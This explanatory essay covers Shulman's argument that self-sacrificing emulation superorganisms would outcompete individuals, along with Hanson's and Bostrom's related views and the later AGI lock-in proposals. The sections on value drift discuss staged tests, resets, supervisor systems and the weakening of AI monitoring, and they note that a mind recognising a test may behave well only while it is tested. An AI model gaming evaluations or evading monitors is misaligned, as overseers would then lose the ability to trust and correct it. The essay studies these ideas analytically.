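# Carl Shulman on brain emulations, superorganisms and Malthusian competition

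## Hanson's emulation economy and Bostrom's warning about evolution

A whole brain emulation, or "em", is software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Nobody has built one, but writers on the future have argued about the idea since the 1990s, largely because anyone with the hardware could copy a trained emulation in moments, which is impossible with a trained person. In 2010, Carl Shulman wrote a seven-page paper on which kinds of emulation would win if the copies had to compete. He argued that the winners would be superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are each willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He thought such groups would make it easier to bring the world under a single order, which could be good or bad.

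In 2010 Shulman was an independent scholar supported by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). He had studied philosophy at Harvard and worked at a hedge fund. On 27 January he gave an Oxford seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, in which he applied his argument to any software able to replace human labour. His report for the institute that year, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, applied it only to emulations. The report builds on two older arguments, one by the economist Robin Hanson about wages and one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about evolution.

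### How near emulation stands

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "emulation" only for a model that produces a brain's outputs by running the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. A model that only matches the outputs is a simulation. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

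Scientists are a long way from emulating a human brain. They have mapped the complete wiring of the fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. The web summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025* puts the largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail at about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. No one has yet recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal's brain. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a software replica of a fly's brain walking and grooming in a simulated body, though the replica cannot form a memory, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). In 2024 a group at Fudan University ran a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, for about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of natural speed. The group had to extrapolate the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, as Schons explains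 in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026).

Schons, who led the 2025 report, gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date for the first human brain emulation, but says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. He expects the first emulations to be generic, built from many individuals' data and carrying no one person's memories. The emulations in Hanson's and Shulman's arguments are skilled people who go on learning, whereas a generic emulation would have to be trained before it could work in a profession.

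Hanson made his case for a world in which artificial intelligence turned out to be so hard that emulation came first. Shulman, replying to a reader of his paper, wrote that he thought emulation probably would not come first. He was asking what would happen if it did, and he thought some of the answers would also apply to other kinds of software mind. More recent opinion supports his view. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) finds essentially no overlap between the dates people expect for human-level AI and for human emulation.

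### Copying until wages meet rent

Hanson (1994) begins *If Uploads Come First* with an emulated contract lawyer (he called emulations "uploads") who neither likes nor dislikes the idea of having copies of herself. Somebody offers to pay for one. Hanson supposes she might well agree if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether its earnings would cover some minimum standard of living. The copy needs no savings, because a lender can advance the price of its hardware and take repayment out of its wages. So there is some income above which she will agree, and copying continues as long as the market pays more than that.

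Copying stops being profitable when the wage falls to the cost of running a copy. In an invented example, a thousand emulated lawyers each earn 20 an hour, and the hardware to run one of them rents for 1. Whoever finances another copy can collect part of the 19 left after rent, so more copies are made and the wage falls. If the wage halves every time the number of lawyers quadruples, then with N lawyers it is 20/√(N/1000). It is 10 at 4,000 lawyers and 5 at 16,000. At 400,000 it is 1, the same as the rent, and one more copy would earn less than its rent. Total pay has meanwhile risen from 20,000 an hour to 400,000. Hanson expected this general pattern, with income per head falling while total wealth rises.

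Shulman restates the mechanism but adds that copying also raises the price of computing, so wage and rent move towards each other. If the rent in the example rose to 2, they would meet at 100,000 lawyers. Whether or not the rent rises, the worker ends up on a subsistence wage, which for an emulation just covers its hardware, power and bandwidth.

Most people would refuse to work on those terms, and Hanson considers whether refusal could stop the decline. If every emulated lawyer held out for 5, copying would stop at 16,000. But a few lawyers willing to accept less would be enough to keep it going. Lenders would seek them out as the borrowers most likely to repay, and their copies would take the jobs of those who held out. Before long, a large share of all contract lawyers would be copies of whichever one accepted the least. Hanson calls this an evolution of values, and it is fast because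 a copy inherits all of its original's attitudes, while a child picks up only some of its parents'.

This is Malthusian competition, in which population grows until the typical member earns only enough to survive. Humans have escaped it for two centuries because economies have grown faster than populations. A baby takes two decades to become a worker, but a copied lawyer can start the same afternoon, so the emulation population can grow as fast as factories build machines and lenders finance them.

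Hanson's mechanism starts only if the hardware rent is below the wage. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the cost of running one human emulation at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, for a mind working at up to about five times human speed. Nobody would copy a lawyer at those prices, but this doesn't refute Hanson, who was assuming that hardware had already become cheap. Cheap hardware may not be enough either. If AI systems can do the same job for less, their price caps what an emulation can earn, and according to the same analysis, emulations would probably never compete with them for cognitive work. Hanson's lawyer would then be unable to get her first loan, and the workers multiplying towards subsistence would be AI systems.

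### Whether such lives are worth living

Hanson does not regard the outcome as a calamity. He argues that emulations who copy themselves until their incomes are low show that they prefer many poorer copies to one richer one, much as parents accept the expense of children over a life of leisure. Selection would also favor this preference, since most of the population would soon descend from people who value life even when it is hard or short. He does not expect emulations to be as poor as possible, because a lineage (all the copies descended from one emulated person) that copied itself recklessly would eventually lose out to one that invested well. Rest would survive if it improved work enough to make up for the lost time. Consumption that did not earn back its cost, which Hanson calls "frills", would disappear.

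In his account, ordinary humans could benefit, provided they own shares in the firms that lend to emulations and do not depend on wages. He recommends taxing copies and giving the proceeds to those who would lose, rather than imposing a ban. He admits in a footnote that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich.

The argument from preference is weaker than it looks. Although the original and the copy start out identical, the original makes the choice and the copy lives with the debt. Competition also selects for minds that approve of such a life, so they would approve whether or not it was good by any other standard. And some copies would have no say at all. Hanson himself warns that if pirates stole a single copy of an emulation, millions of illicit copies might be tortured into slave labour. Still, none of this shows that a hard-working emulation must be miserable.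 In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) cautions against judging this by imagining how we would feel in the worker's place.

### Two ways for competition to go wrong

Ten years after Hanson's article, Bostrom (2004) used the same economics in *The Future of Human Evolution* and reached a darker conclusion. He argued against what he called the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution will keep leading somewhere good because it has so far led to minds and culture. He described two futures in which life keeps growing more complex and productive but loses everything that made it worth having.

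In the first scenario, emulations begin to trade parts of themselves. Neuroscience advances until engineers can isolate a mental faculty and connect it to faculties from other minds. An emulation can then rent a better arithmetic module by the minute instead of keeping its own, and later do the same for language and then for managing its own life. Modules built to a common standard work together better and earn more, so there is pressure to standardise. Cheaper competitors gradually push out emulations who prefer to do their own thinking. In the end there may be no whole minds left, only an efficient economy of components in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom calls the emulations who start this process the mindless outsourcers. He concedes that faculties might work well only in roughly human-sized bundles, in which case the scenario fails, but he sees no good reason to be confident of that.

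In the second future, "all work and no fun", minds remain conscious but lose humour, love, games, art and friendship. These were useful to our ancestors, or at least did them no great harm, but nothing guarantees that they will stay useful. Fitness might come to require endless drudgery aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Extravagant displays, from peacocks' tails to poetry, are widespread in nature because they advertise hidden qualities, but Bostrom doubts that this function would preserve what we value. Much of that display serves sexual selection, and emulations reproduce by copying. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly would also certify its qualities with less effort than a poem requires. In addition, many extravagant signals are simply wasteful.

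Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for beings that keep consciousness and pursuits valued for their own sake. He and Hanson largely agree about what would happen to them, since much of what Bostrom wants to save would count as what Hanson calls frills, or consumption that does not pay for itself. But they judge the result differently. Hanson asks what the future population would prefer, while Bostrom asks whether it would contain the things that give life value, and he would not be reassured if it had evolved to be content without them.

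Bostrom claims only that unguided evolution may lead to either future. He sees no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that it would, but says that if so, only one kind of remedy would work.

### Why Bostrom thought only a singleton could steer evolution

One remedy would be to keep the harmful variants from appearing. Bostrom grants that emulations could rule out mutation in the narrow sense by checking each copy against the original before starting it. But minds also change as they grow, learn, enhance themselves, combine their faculties with others' and meet new ideas, and no one could foresee all the results. Preventing these changes would require a static society that allowed no experiments. A more basic difficulty is that some people alive today would happily copy themselves without limit and give up leisure to get ahead. Just a few of them in the founding population would be enough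 to defeat the remedy, and Bostrom sees no ethical way to remove them. He calls prevention a "non-starter", useful at most as a supplement.

The other remedy is to change the incentives. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic ways of living, so that the agents worth having are the ones that thrive. Bostrom thinks markets would not do this on their own, partly because the survival of such agents is a public good. A million people may all want it, but each will leave the others to pay for it.

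A single country that suppressed selection at home would grow more slowly than its rivals. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one power doubles its economy every period while its neighbour, which spends something on art and leisure, grows by 90%. After fifty periods the first economy is about thirteen times the size of the second. Shulman's paper mentions emulation economies that might double every few weeks, and at that pace fifty periods would take two or three years. A country that suppresses selection at home therefore still faces selection among countries. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that enforces itself. Any of these could work because it would have no outside rival to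 punish it for being less productive than it might be.

The weak point in the argument is the word "only", because a eudaemonic country that falls to a thirteenth of its neighbour's size has not disappeared. If property rights hold, it may go on as before while its share of the world shrinks. Hanson expected emulations to respect property as long as society integrated them, so he would see little to fear in that. Bostrom doubts that the strong would respect the property of the weak indefinitely. He also counts the shrinking share as a disaster in itself, because fitness-maximisers would use up resources in space that could have supported better lives. A reader who rejects both points will not think a singleton necessary, and one who accepts them must still weigh the benefit against Bostrom's own warning that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent.

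Shulman accepts the competitive premise. In his paper, wages fall to the cost of hardware, and even a modest advantage in productivity then lets one lineage outbid the rest for the machines they need to exist. But neither Hanson nor Bostrom explored very far whether the competitors could coordinate. In Hanson's article, wages collapse only if there are enough willing copiers that they "can't effectively conspire to keep their wages high", as he puts it in a footnote, and he remarks elsewhere that a family of copies might decide centrally how many of itself to make. Bostrom describes what a singleton would have to do but says less about how rivals would form one, beyond mentioning better surveillance, lie detection, diplomacy or a series of catastrophes. Copying multiplies the competitors, but it also produces workers who begin with identical aims, and Shulman asked whether such minds could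 coordinate well enough to stop the process.

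## Why groups of self-sacrificing copies would outcompete individuals

### What a group gains by deleting its members

Shulman first points out that people tire, doing their best work for a small part of the day and none while asleep, whereas a lineage of emulations can regularly save a worker's state and pick out the moment when she was sharpest. When a short job comes in, the lineage starts a copy from that saved state, has it do the job and deletes it, which frees the hardware for another fresh copy. Scott Alexander, on Slate Star Codex, gives the example of an emulated surgeon who sleeps for one night and never again. A rested copy operates until it begins to tire, finishes its current operation and disappears, and another rested copy takes the next patient. If a job needs preparation, one copy can read the case file first, and the lineage then saves its state and starts the working copies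 from there.

Shulman thought this might raise output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, a book-length forecast of an emulation economy, estimates the saving at a factor of two or three. Most of it probably comes from doing without sleep and leisure. In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, Hanson estimates that tiredness lowers mental performance by only about 0.1% a minute and that breaks need only take up a tenth of the working day. But hardware that runs twenty-four hours a day yields three times as much as it would with an emulation who works eight hours, and twice as much as with one who works the twelve that Hanson expects. The drawback is that deleting a copy also deletes whatever it learned on the job, which matters a great deal in research but hardly at all for a routine operation.

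This gain comes only once. Shulman expected more from training, where each improvement builds on the last. A lineage could put ten thousand copies of an accountant through ten thousand different courses, test them all, start the next round from the best one and delete the rest. It could also alter the software to imitate drugs, surgery or genetic changes, though Shulman expected most such alterations to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill. If each round raised productivity by 1% (an invented figure), seventy rounds would double it. An accountant who wanted all her copies to live would have to support the 9,999 that weren't chosen in the first round. Rivals could adopt any lessons that work on everyone, but the more lessons depend on the quirks of one brain, the further ahead the experimenting lineage would get.

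### Why a copy might accept deletion

None of this works if the copies try to escape, but Shulman thinks several quite different beliefs, some of which people already hold, could make them willing to sacrifice themselves. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, roughly an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and traits, rather than personal identity itself. On that view, a traveller loses nothing important in a teletransporter that destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that she survives, while slightly fewer thought that she dies.

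Shulman recognises that the surgeon's copy is worse off than the traveller, whose successor remembers everything up to the last second. The copy leaves behind only siblings, who share its life up to this morning and know nothing of the operation. Hanson had compared this kind of loss to forgetting a night of drinking, which seems fair for a copy that lives an hour. The comparison gets weaker the longer the copy lives, since few people would be indifferent to losing ten years.

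Copies might also sacrifice themselves for reasons that do not depend on any theory of identity. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies were there to take up her projects and commitments. Someone who cares only about doing the most good might agree to be replaced by a copy who would do more.

Even a selfish emulation has a reason to produce unselfish descendants. Suppose that A is about to split into B and C and cares equally about both. Later, B may have the chance to give up 1 so that C gains 10. A would want B to do this, but B will refuse if she cares only about herself. A therefore does better by her own values if she first trains herself into someone whose copies will care about one another. Shulman's argument depends on such training being effective, and he relies on the same mass experiments to find out how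 to do it.

It does not need most people to be like this. As with Hanson's lawyers, a few willing and skilled originals would be enough.

### How an advantage becomes dominance

Suppose, with invented numbers, that hardware rents for $1 an hour and that an ordinary emulation does one unit of work in that time, which sells for $1. She can just pay her rent. A superorganism whose copies each do three units an hour on the same hardware earns $3 per copy and can use the $2 left after rent to start more copies. Their extra work pushes the price down, and the superorganism can keep expanding until its copies only break even, at about $0.33 a unit. The ordinary emulation then earns a third of her rent. She also can't cover her rent if the price of work stays at $1 and the superorganism bids the rent up to $3. Even a 5% advantage could push the price of work down to about $0.95, and an emulation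 without savings could not keep paying $1 in rent.

The result depends on near-perfect competition. Hanson expects almost all wages to settle within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware, so they could stay somewhat above that cost. If the superorganism stopped expanding while its copies still earned four times their rent, the ordinary emulation would earn a third more than her own rent and survive. Emulations who owned capital could live on it, and those in trades the superorganism had not mastered would face no competition from the superorganism. Shulman allows for some of this, since he is describing an unregulated market and self-concerned emulations who depend on wages, and he expects superorganisms of one sort or another to become most of the population.

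A superorganism would also have a reason to stop expanding early, which is to recover what it spent on training experiments. If an improved emulation copies itself as fast as it can, wages drop back to subsistence and whoever paid for the experiments recovers very little. Software companies use copyright to deal with this problem, but Shulman doubts that it would be enough for emulations, because labour would be a far larger part of business costs than any program is today, making piracy more tempting. Copies who shared the superorganism's aims could choose not to multiply. In the illustration, a superorganism that held the price at 0.95 would keep ordinary emulations out and still clear 1.85 on each unit of rent, which it could spend on more experiments. This restraint would not stop outsiders from stealing a copy.

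A government could ban all this within its borders but, as in Bostrom's argument, it would then fall behind any country that allowed it. Shulman adds that other governments might drop their own bans to keep up, and that the leading country could soon have most of the world's economic and military power.

Such a country might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines two powers, one made up of superorganisms and the other of self-concerned individuals. Either can destroy the other by striking first, but the retaliation will kill 90% of the attacker's population. If the individuals attack, each faces a 90% chance of death. For the superorganisms, such losses are no worse than everyday deletion, because they can replace the dead as they build new hardware with the spoils. Growing back from a tenth takes a little over three doublings, or about ten weeks if the economy doubles every three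 weeks.

The example includes little detail about the hardware. If retaliation destroyed nine tenths of the machines and power stations too, the victor would have lost most of its wealth, and Hanson thinks that emulations with no fear of death would still fear the destruction war brings. Self-concerned emulations could also keep backups somewhere safe, and those who regarded restoration from a backup as survival would not think they faced a 90% chance of death. A weaker version of Shulman's point still holds, because deterrence works by threatening something the other side values, and a superorganism places less value on the lives of its current members.

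### Hanson's case for contracts

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a 2011 reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that property rights, contracts and trade could deliver most of these gains cheaply, without anyone's devotion to a group. Farmers have long starved when their land yielded too little, and have lost out to more efficient farmers. Emulations have an advantage over farmers because the terms can be settled before a copy exists. The original agrees that the copy will start with certain resources and that its life will end when it can no longer pay. Competition would favour people who accept such deals peacefully, but Hanson thinks this would take much less selection than breeding loyalty to a superorganism. Emulations would need property law anyway, to stop copies of other people from robbing or enslaving them, and applying it within a lineage would add little cost.

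The difficulty is getting the copy to honour the deal. A reader on Overcoming Bias asked why an emulation who had promised to choose death over a low wage would keep the promise, and what it would lose by breaking it.

Hanson and Shulman had already argued about this in November 2008, in blog posts that Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Shulman described a Google server farm running millions of emulated copies of one woman, Alice, all expert in a programming language that has just become obsolete. Emulations called Bobs know the new language and work for less, so Google will soon evict the Alices. This means killing a close-knit group of millions and leaving no copy to carry on. Shulman asked whether they would go peacefully. They would have potential allies, since most other emulations could expect the same fate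 before long, as well as numbers and skills, which often count for more in a revolt than legal title does.

Shulman saw a dilemma in the story. If the Alices resisted, Hanson's property rights would fail, and human investors would probably lose their capital. If whole lineages submitted, someone must have found a reliable way to make them obey, and could use it to build a singleton.

Hanson denied that the emulations' obedience would have to be abnormal. People with ordinary personalities, he wrote, have accepted mass slavery, the starvation of the poor and the killing of the unproductive old, mostly in cultures that were not totalitarian. He also listed precautions against revolt. Lenders could install devices that disable hardware due for repossession, or introduce new versions gradually so that the emulations who lost out would not all have reason to rebel at once. They could train each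 lineage in several ways so that no single change would wipe it out, and choose emulations who had never revolted, even in simulated tests. Finally, he suggested letting other copies of the same mind own the hardware and switch it off. This concedes a good deal to Shulman, because an emulation who lets another copy of herself switch her off is already close to belonging to a superorganism.

The historical argument is shaky because many of the people Hanson mentions had no choice, so their submission is better evidence that force works than that contracts do. His better answer is retirement, which he says lenders might have to guarantee. The cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, so an Alice slowed to a thousandth of her working speed needs a thousandth of the rent. Retirement is therefore cheap for a lineage at the end of its career, but less cheap for the surgeon.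 If a new copy retired every hour, the retired copies would cost as much as the working one after about six weeks. At a millionth of normal speed, which Hanson thinks feasible, that would take more than a century, though each retired copy would experience only half a minute a year. A self-concerned emulation who would accept that, or storage with some prospect of revival, could do nearly everything Shulman's volunteers do. But Hanson expected competition to favour cultures that managed without such guarantees.

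Shulman agreed that the precautions could work and took this as support for his conclusion that Hanson's scenario required powerful methods of control. He asked Hanson how likely it was that a secret government project with a six-month lead would use those methods to set up a singleton. Hanson gave no figure. He answered that lenders already repossess cars and employers already check work histories, and that neither practice comes close to producing a world regime. He asked for the model behind Shulman's fear, and Shulman said he had one but would need a number of posts to explain it.

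Obedience need not involve loyalty to other copies. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), argued that owners would favour docile emulations because they would not have to spend anything on frightening them into work. Such workers might accept deletion as readily as the members of a superorganism, but they would be serving their owner's aims. The productivity gains Shulman describes would still occur, and they would go to the owners.

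### How large the groups would grow

Hanson's other objection is that values tend to be less unified at larger scales. A single brain has more unified values than a family or a species, and a team or firm has more unified values than a nation. He also notes that shared values do not guarantee coordinated action, and that evolution has long been adapting human minds to loyal teams, so adapting them further would probably reduce something else, such as mental agility. He grants that copies of one intensely trained emulation might fill all the positions in some range of jobs and would coordinate a bit better as a result, but he sees no reason for this to spread much further.

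Shulman's precedents come from creatures that could not copy themselves. No nation has been able to fill all its jobs with copies of one person, so the fact that members of a nation don't share values as members of a team do may not tell us much about emulations. But Shulman does not explain in any detail why a lineage that dominates surgery should also dominate accountancy, and his market argument alone would allow a different superorganism to dominate each trade.

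By 2016 Hanson had included many of Shulman's ideas in his own forecast. Most emulations in *The Age of Em* are temporary copies who end after a short task and think of this as forgetting rather than death. Most wages go to the thousand most productive "clans", his word for lineages. Members of a clan trust one another more than identical twins do now, and the clan acts as a unit in finance, politics and wage bargaining. Yet clans do not replace firms and cities. Hanson expects them to cause worse nepotism than families do today, and thinks other institutions will need strong policies to suppress it. On Overcoming Bias he compares this with modern institutions, which gain more from flexibility and specialisation than they lose by giving up the extra cooperation of strong family clans. Such policies could be harder to enforce among emulations, because Hanson also expects shifting coalitions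 of clans to dominate the politics of the firms and cities that would have to adopt them.

If competition is as severe as Shulman supposes, Hanson must show more than that contracts capture most of the gains. Suppose lineages working under contract produced 2.8 units for each unit of rent and a superorganism produced 3. At a price of one third, the contract workers would earn about 0.93 for each unit of rent and lose their hardware. But if the superorganism spent a tenth of its output keeping its members loyal, it would be left with 2.7 and lose to the contract workers. A small difference in costs could therefore settle the outcome, and neither man estimated it. Shulman does not say what share of work comes in pieces short enough for disposable copies, or how much of what a lineage learns about training would be useless to its rivals. Hanson does not estimate the cost of shared values or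 of guarding against evicted borrowers. He wrote that he did not know which of his precautions against revolt would work best, but would bet that something would work.

Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), written with help from Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, applies similar reasoning to AI workers rather than emulations. Patel imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of one AI chief executive. The firm would no longer have employees pursuing their own aims, and it could copy a successful team or a whole company as easily as a single worker. It could also merge what its copies learned back into a central model, which would remove the main drawback of Hanson's short-lived emulations. Patel expects much larger firms as a result, but he doubts that one firm must absorb the whole economy, because a firm's internal plans drift from reality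 unless profits and losses correct them. He puts only 25% confidence in this picture. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025), in *Transformative AI and Firms*, list the structure of such firms among the open questions. Like Shulman's superorganism, Patel's firm depends on its copies continuing to share its aims after they have specialised and started work.

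## How saved copies could keep values from drifting

Two copies of one person start out wanting the same things but soon differ. For example, a copy that spends a month investigating fraud might turn cynical, while one that spends the month helping the victims might not. If this went on for long, a superorganism would become little more than a large family. Shulman thought it could prevent this drift with the same saved states and deletions that make it productive.

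### Testing one mind and employing it many times

A lineage could save an emulated police officer's state when she is rested and seems honest. It then starts thousands of copies from that state and tests them in staged situations. One copy finds cash with no witness around, and another gets an order from her captain to get rid of evidence. Examiners also give the copies psychological tests and observe their software directly. If too many take the cash, the lineage discards the state and tries another. If they pass, it starts working officers from the same state and replaces each with a fresh copy before the job has time to change her. Shulman supposes that members of a superorganism would consent to this.

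An ordinary police force can't do anything similar, since a recruit who turns down a bribe at the academy may have different values after ten years on the job. The lineage tests the same mind that it will employ, and if it replaces its officers daily, the examiners only need to consider what can happen to an officer in one day.

Bostrom had objected that checking copies before they start does not stop them from changing later, as they learn and grow. Shulman's officers do learn, but nothing they learn outlasts the shift, so each new copy needs a briefing on what has happened since the lineage saved her state. If the briefing grows by a minute a day, it takes up half of an eight-hour shift after eight months. The lineage can have one copy read the briefing and then save her state, but the examiners then have a new mind to test. Values can still drift at these updates. Changes too small to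 notice in one update could add up over a hundred, unless the examiners compare each new state with the original as well as the previous one.

### Hanson's doubts about a single template

On Overcoming Bias, Hanson guessed that Shulman was thinking of a mind's values as a small file that takes few resources to store and to use in every part of a large system. Hanson doubted that values can be separated from the rest of a mind so easily. When the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and he thought that finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources.

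This objection doesn't apply when the lineage resets the police officer, because it restores her whole saved mind and doesn't need to know where her honesty is stored. The objection matters when the lineage wants to keep something a copy has learned. After a year among fraudsters, an officer may be very good at spotting them but also more inclined to excuse them. If both come from the same changes in her brain, the lineage can't keep the skill without also keeping the leniency.

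Hanson also thought that a lineage limited to brief copies of one mind would innovate much less. Copies that have adapted to different tasks may be impossible to merge, and the mind that does best on average may be much worse at each task than that task's best specialist. That would be a serious handicap in the market Shulman describes, where a small advantage decides who can pay the rent.

A superorganism could keep a separate template for each trade, but it would have to test them all. If testing a template took a million hours of running time, it would add only 1% to the running time of a template that did 100 million hours of police work. For a specialist needed for only 100,000 hours, testing would take ten times as long as the work. Resets therefore suit jobs that many workers do in much the same way. They suit soldiers, police and clerks better than inventors, and those are also the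 workers a government most needs to trust.

### Supervising the minds that must keep learning

Twelve years later Shulman returned to the subject with two co-authors in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), which the research group Forethought released the next year as *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as software that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They expect it to arrive before emulations and to give its designers more control over its goals than emulations would, since each copy of a human might put its own happiness first. They use "lock-in" for the point after which an important feature of the long-term future is largely settled, and they argue that AGI would make extreme kinds of it possible. An institution staffed by AGI systems could pursue almost any set of values for millions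 of years, and plausibly trillions.

Storing the values is the easy part. A computer can keep several copies of each piece of data and use the version found in most of them. Each extra copy makes it much less likely that random damage will corrupt the majority. An earthquake could still destroy a data centre, so the institution would keep more copies on other continents. However, Finnveden and colleagues point out that error correction only stops a computer from making mistakes. An AI could read an argument and change its mind without any such mistake. They also accept much of Hanson's point about values. Humans seem to hold theirs as a mixture of intuitions, rules of thumb and habits of thought, and if AI systems do the same, learning could sometimes shift their goals.

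In the paper's design, only workers who don't need long experience often return to a tested state. A system that has spent years on an engineering project can't do this, so less experienced systems supervise it and keep retesting its motives. The supervisors may not know enough to judge every decision, but they could block a catastrophic one, especially if they had tools for reading the other system's thoughts. For research and engineering, the paper suggests experimenting to find the smallest change that would give a trusted system a particular skill, then testing the result. This is a reasonable answer to Hanson's worry about templates if small changes are enough.

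The supervisors also have to tell drift from learning. Suppose an AI with orders to preserve democracy studies the subject for ten years and decides that the country needs a new voting system. A fresh copy of the same AI might be appalled. Finnveden and colleagues would give the fresh copy a faithful summary of the reasoning and treat a confident rejection as a sign of drift. They admit in a footnote that omissions from the summary can easily make a good decision sound terrible, so the copy may need a very high bar for objecting. They would also start several copies of the original and give them the evidence and arguments in different orders, to check whether the verdict depends on the order rather than on the original values.

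Against random errors, they propose a majority vote. Three judges who each err in 1% of cases, independently of one another, will produce a wrong majority with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

which is 0.03%, or about one case in 3,400. With five judges it is about one in 100,000. But if half of each judge's errors come from a flaw that they all share, the vote is wrong in just over 0.5% of cases, and no number of extra judges will bring it below 0.5%. Copies of one mind share every flaw it had when the lineage saved it. The paper therefore recommends judges with slightly different backgrounds, although giving them different experiences also gives them a chance to drift.

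Staged tests have a similar weakness. If a mind can recognise a test, every copy of it may behave well until the test is over. Resetting a copy erases its memory of earlier tests, but that won't help if the situation looks staged. The institution would then depend more on watching its systems at work. Developers already have one AI agent review another's actions and written reasoning. But based on its pre-release tests of models, the UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

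If a question keeps producing disagreement, the institution can refuse to consider it. It could shield its AI systems from the troublesome argument, stop philosophical inquiry or, in the extreme case, halt technological progress. This is close to the static society that Bostrom thought prevention would require. Finnveden and colleagues can allow for it because they assume an institution that already has unchallenged military and economic power. Such an institution can survive being slow and wasteful, and it can forbid anyone to build better AI. The disadvantages Hanson described would not bring it down, but they would be a serious handicap for a superorganism that still had to beat its rivals, as in the 2010 paper.

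Finnveden and colleagues claim such stability is feasible but say little about how likely it is. They think an institution could probably remove almost any internal source of drift it wanted to, but they have no argument that rules out every source. Somebody would first have to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI want what its designers intend. They also say one could reasonably argue that the future will probably be Darwinian, with life evolving towards maximal reproductive fitness. Bostrom's fear could still come true if nobody built a stable institution in time.

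### A police force that never changes sides

The values that an institution preserves may be terrible. Shulman wrote in 2010 that billions of copies from the same saved states could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, and that they might enforce a liberal constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, he explained why such a regime could last longer than earlier ones. Rulers have always had to draw their security forces from some part of the population and keep them loyal. If most people turn against the government, soldiers and police become less likely to shoot at protesters. A ruler who could set the loyalties of AI forces would not have this problem. Shulman mentioned someone who had reversed the political leanings of a GPT model with a little extra training on conservative material. That training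 changed only the model's output, and he said the danger depends on whether setting an AI's real motives becomes as easy.

Shulman's 2010 paper imagines enough copies to assign one to each of the other residents. Finnveden and colleagues estimated that renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching one person day and night would have cost about $88,000 a year, if software able to do it had existed. They also estimated that the price of computing had historically fallen by a factor of six or more per decade. If it kept falling sixfold per decade, the cost would be about $2,400 a year after twenty years.

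In the same interview, Shulman considered what it would take for a democracy to last a billion years. Suppose one election cycle in fifty produces a dictator, who programs AI police to enforce the regime forever and leaves a copy of his own mind in charge, perhaps adjusted to stay true to his original ideology. Democracy then has a 98% chance of surviving each cycle. With an election every four years, its chance of lasting 200 years (50 cycles) is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, and its chance of lasting 800 years (200 cycles) is under 2%. To have an even chance of surviving a million elections, a democracy would have to reduce the risk to about one in 1.4 million per election.

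The calculation assumes that the dictatorship never ends. Many dictatorships have ended, and *AGI and Lock-in* reports conflicting evidence about how much the rulers' mortality contributed. Caplan thought that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But the researcher Anders Sandberg found that without ageing the average dictator would hold power for only four more years. If Sandberg is right, most of the permanence in Shulman's example would have to come from the police rather than the copy of the dictator.

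Shulman concluded that a society that wants to keep changing for a very long time must make this one outcome impossible. It might use much the same tools as the dictator. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists every source of change except those it has chosen to accept, such as voting or moral reflection.

Voting would need protection, because loyal copies could take over a democracy without violence. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either regulate their creation or change the rule of one person, one vote. A party that lost an election by 30 million votes to 20 million could win the next one by creating 11 million loyal voters.

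### Whether consent is enough

Even if a lineage served a good government, resetting its members might wrong them. *AGI and Lock-in* warns that frequent resets would have "severe ethical problems if applied to human minds", and an emulated police officer has a human mind. Finnveden and colleagues think it may be possible to design AI systems that resets do not harm. They analyse the method anyway, partly because unscrupulous people might use it.

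In a 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman said he would be very uncomfortable treating an AI as disposable if it could live a particular person's life, with that person's apparent emotions and goals. He was less sure about current systems. Developers constantly start copies of a model and soon destroy them, so he thought a strict rule against taking any chance of wrongdoing would ban AI research as we know it. He preferred to put effort into understanding the models, including through research by people outside the companies that sell them.

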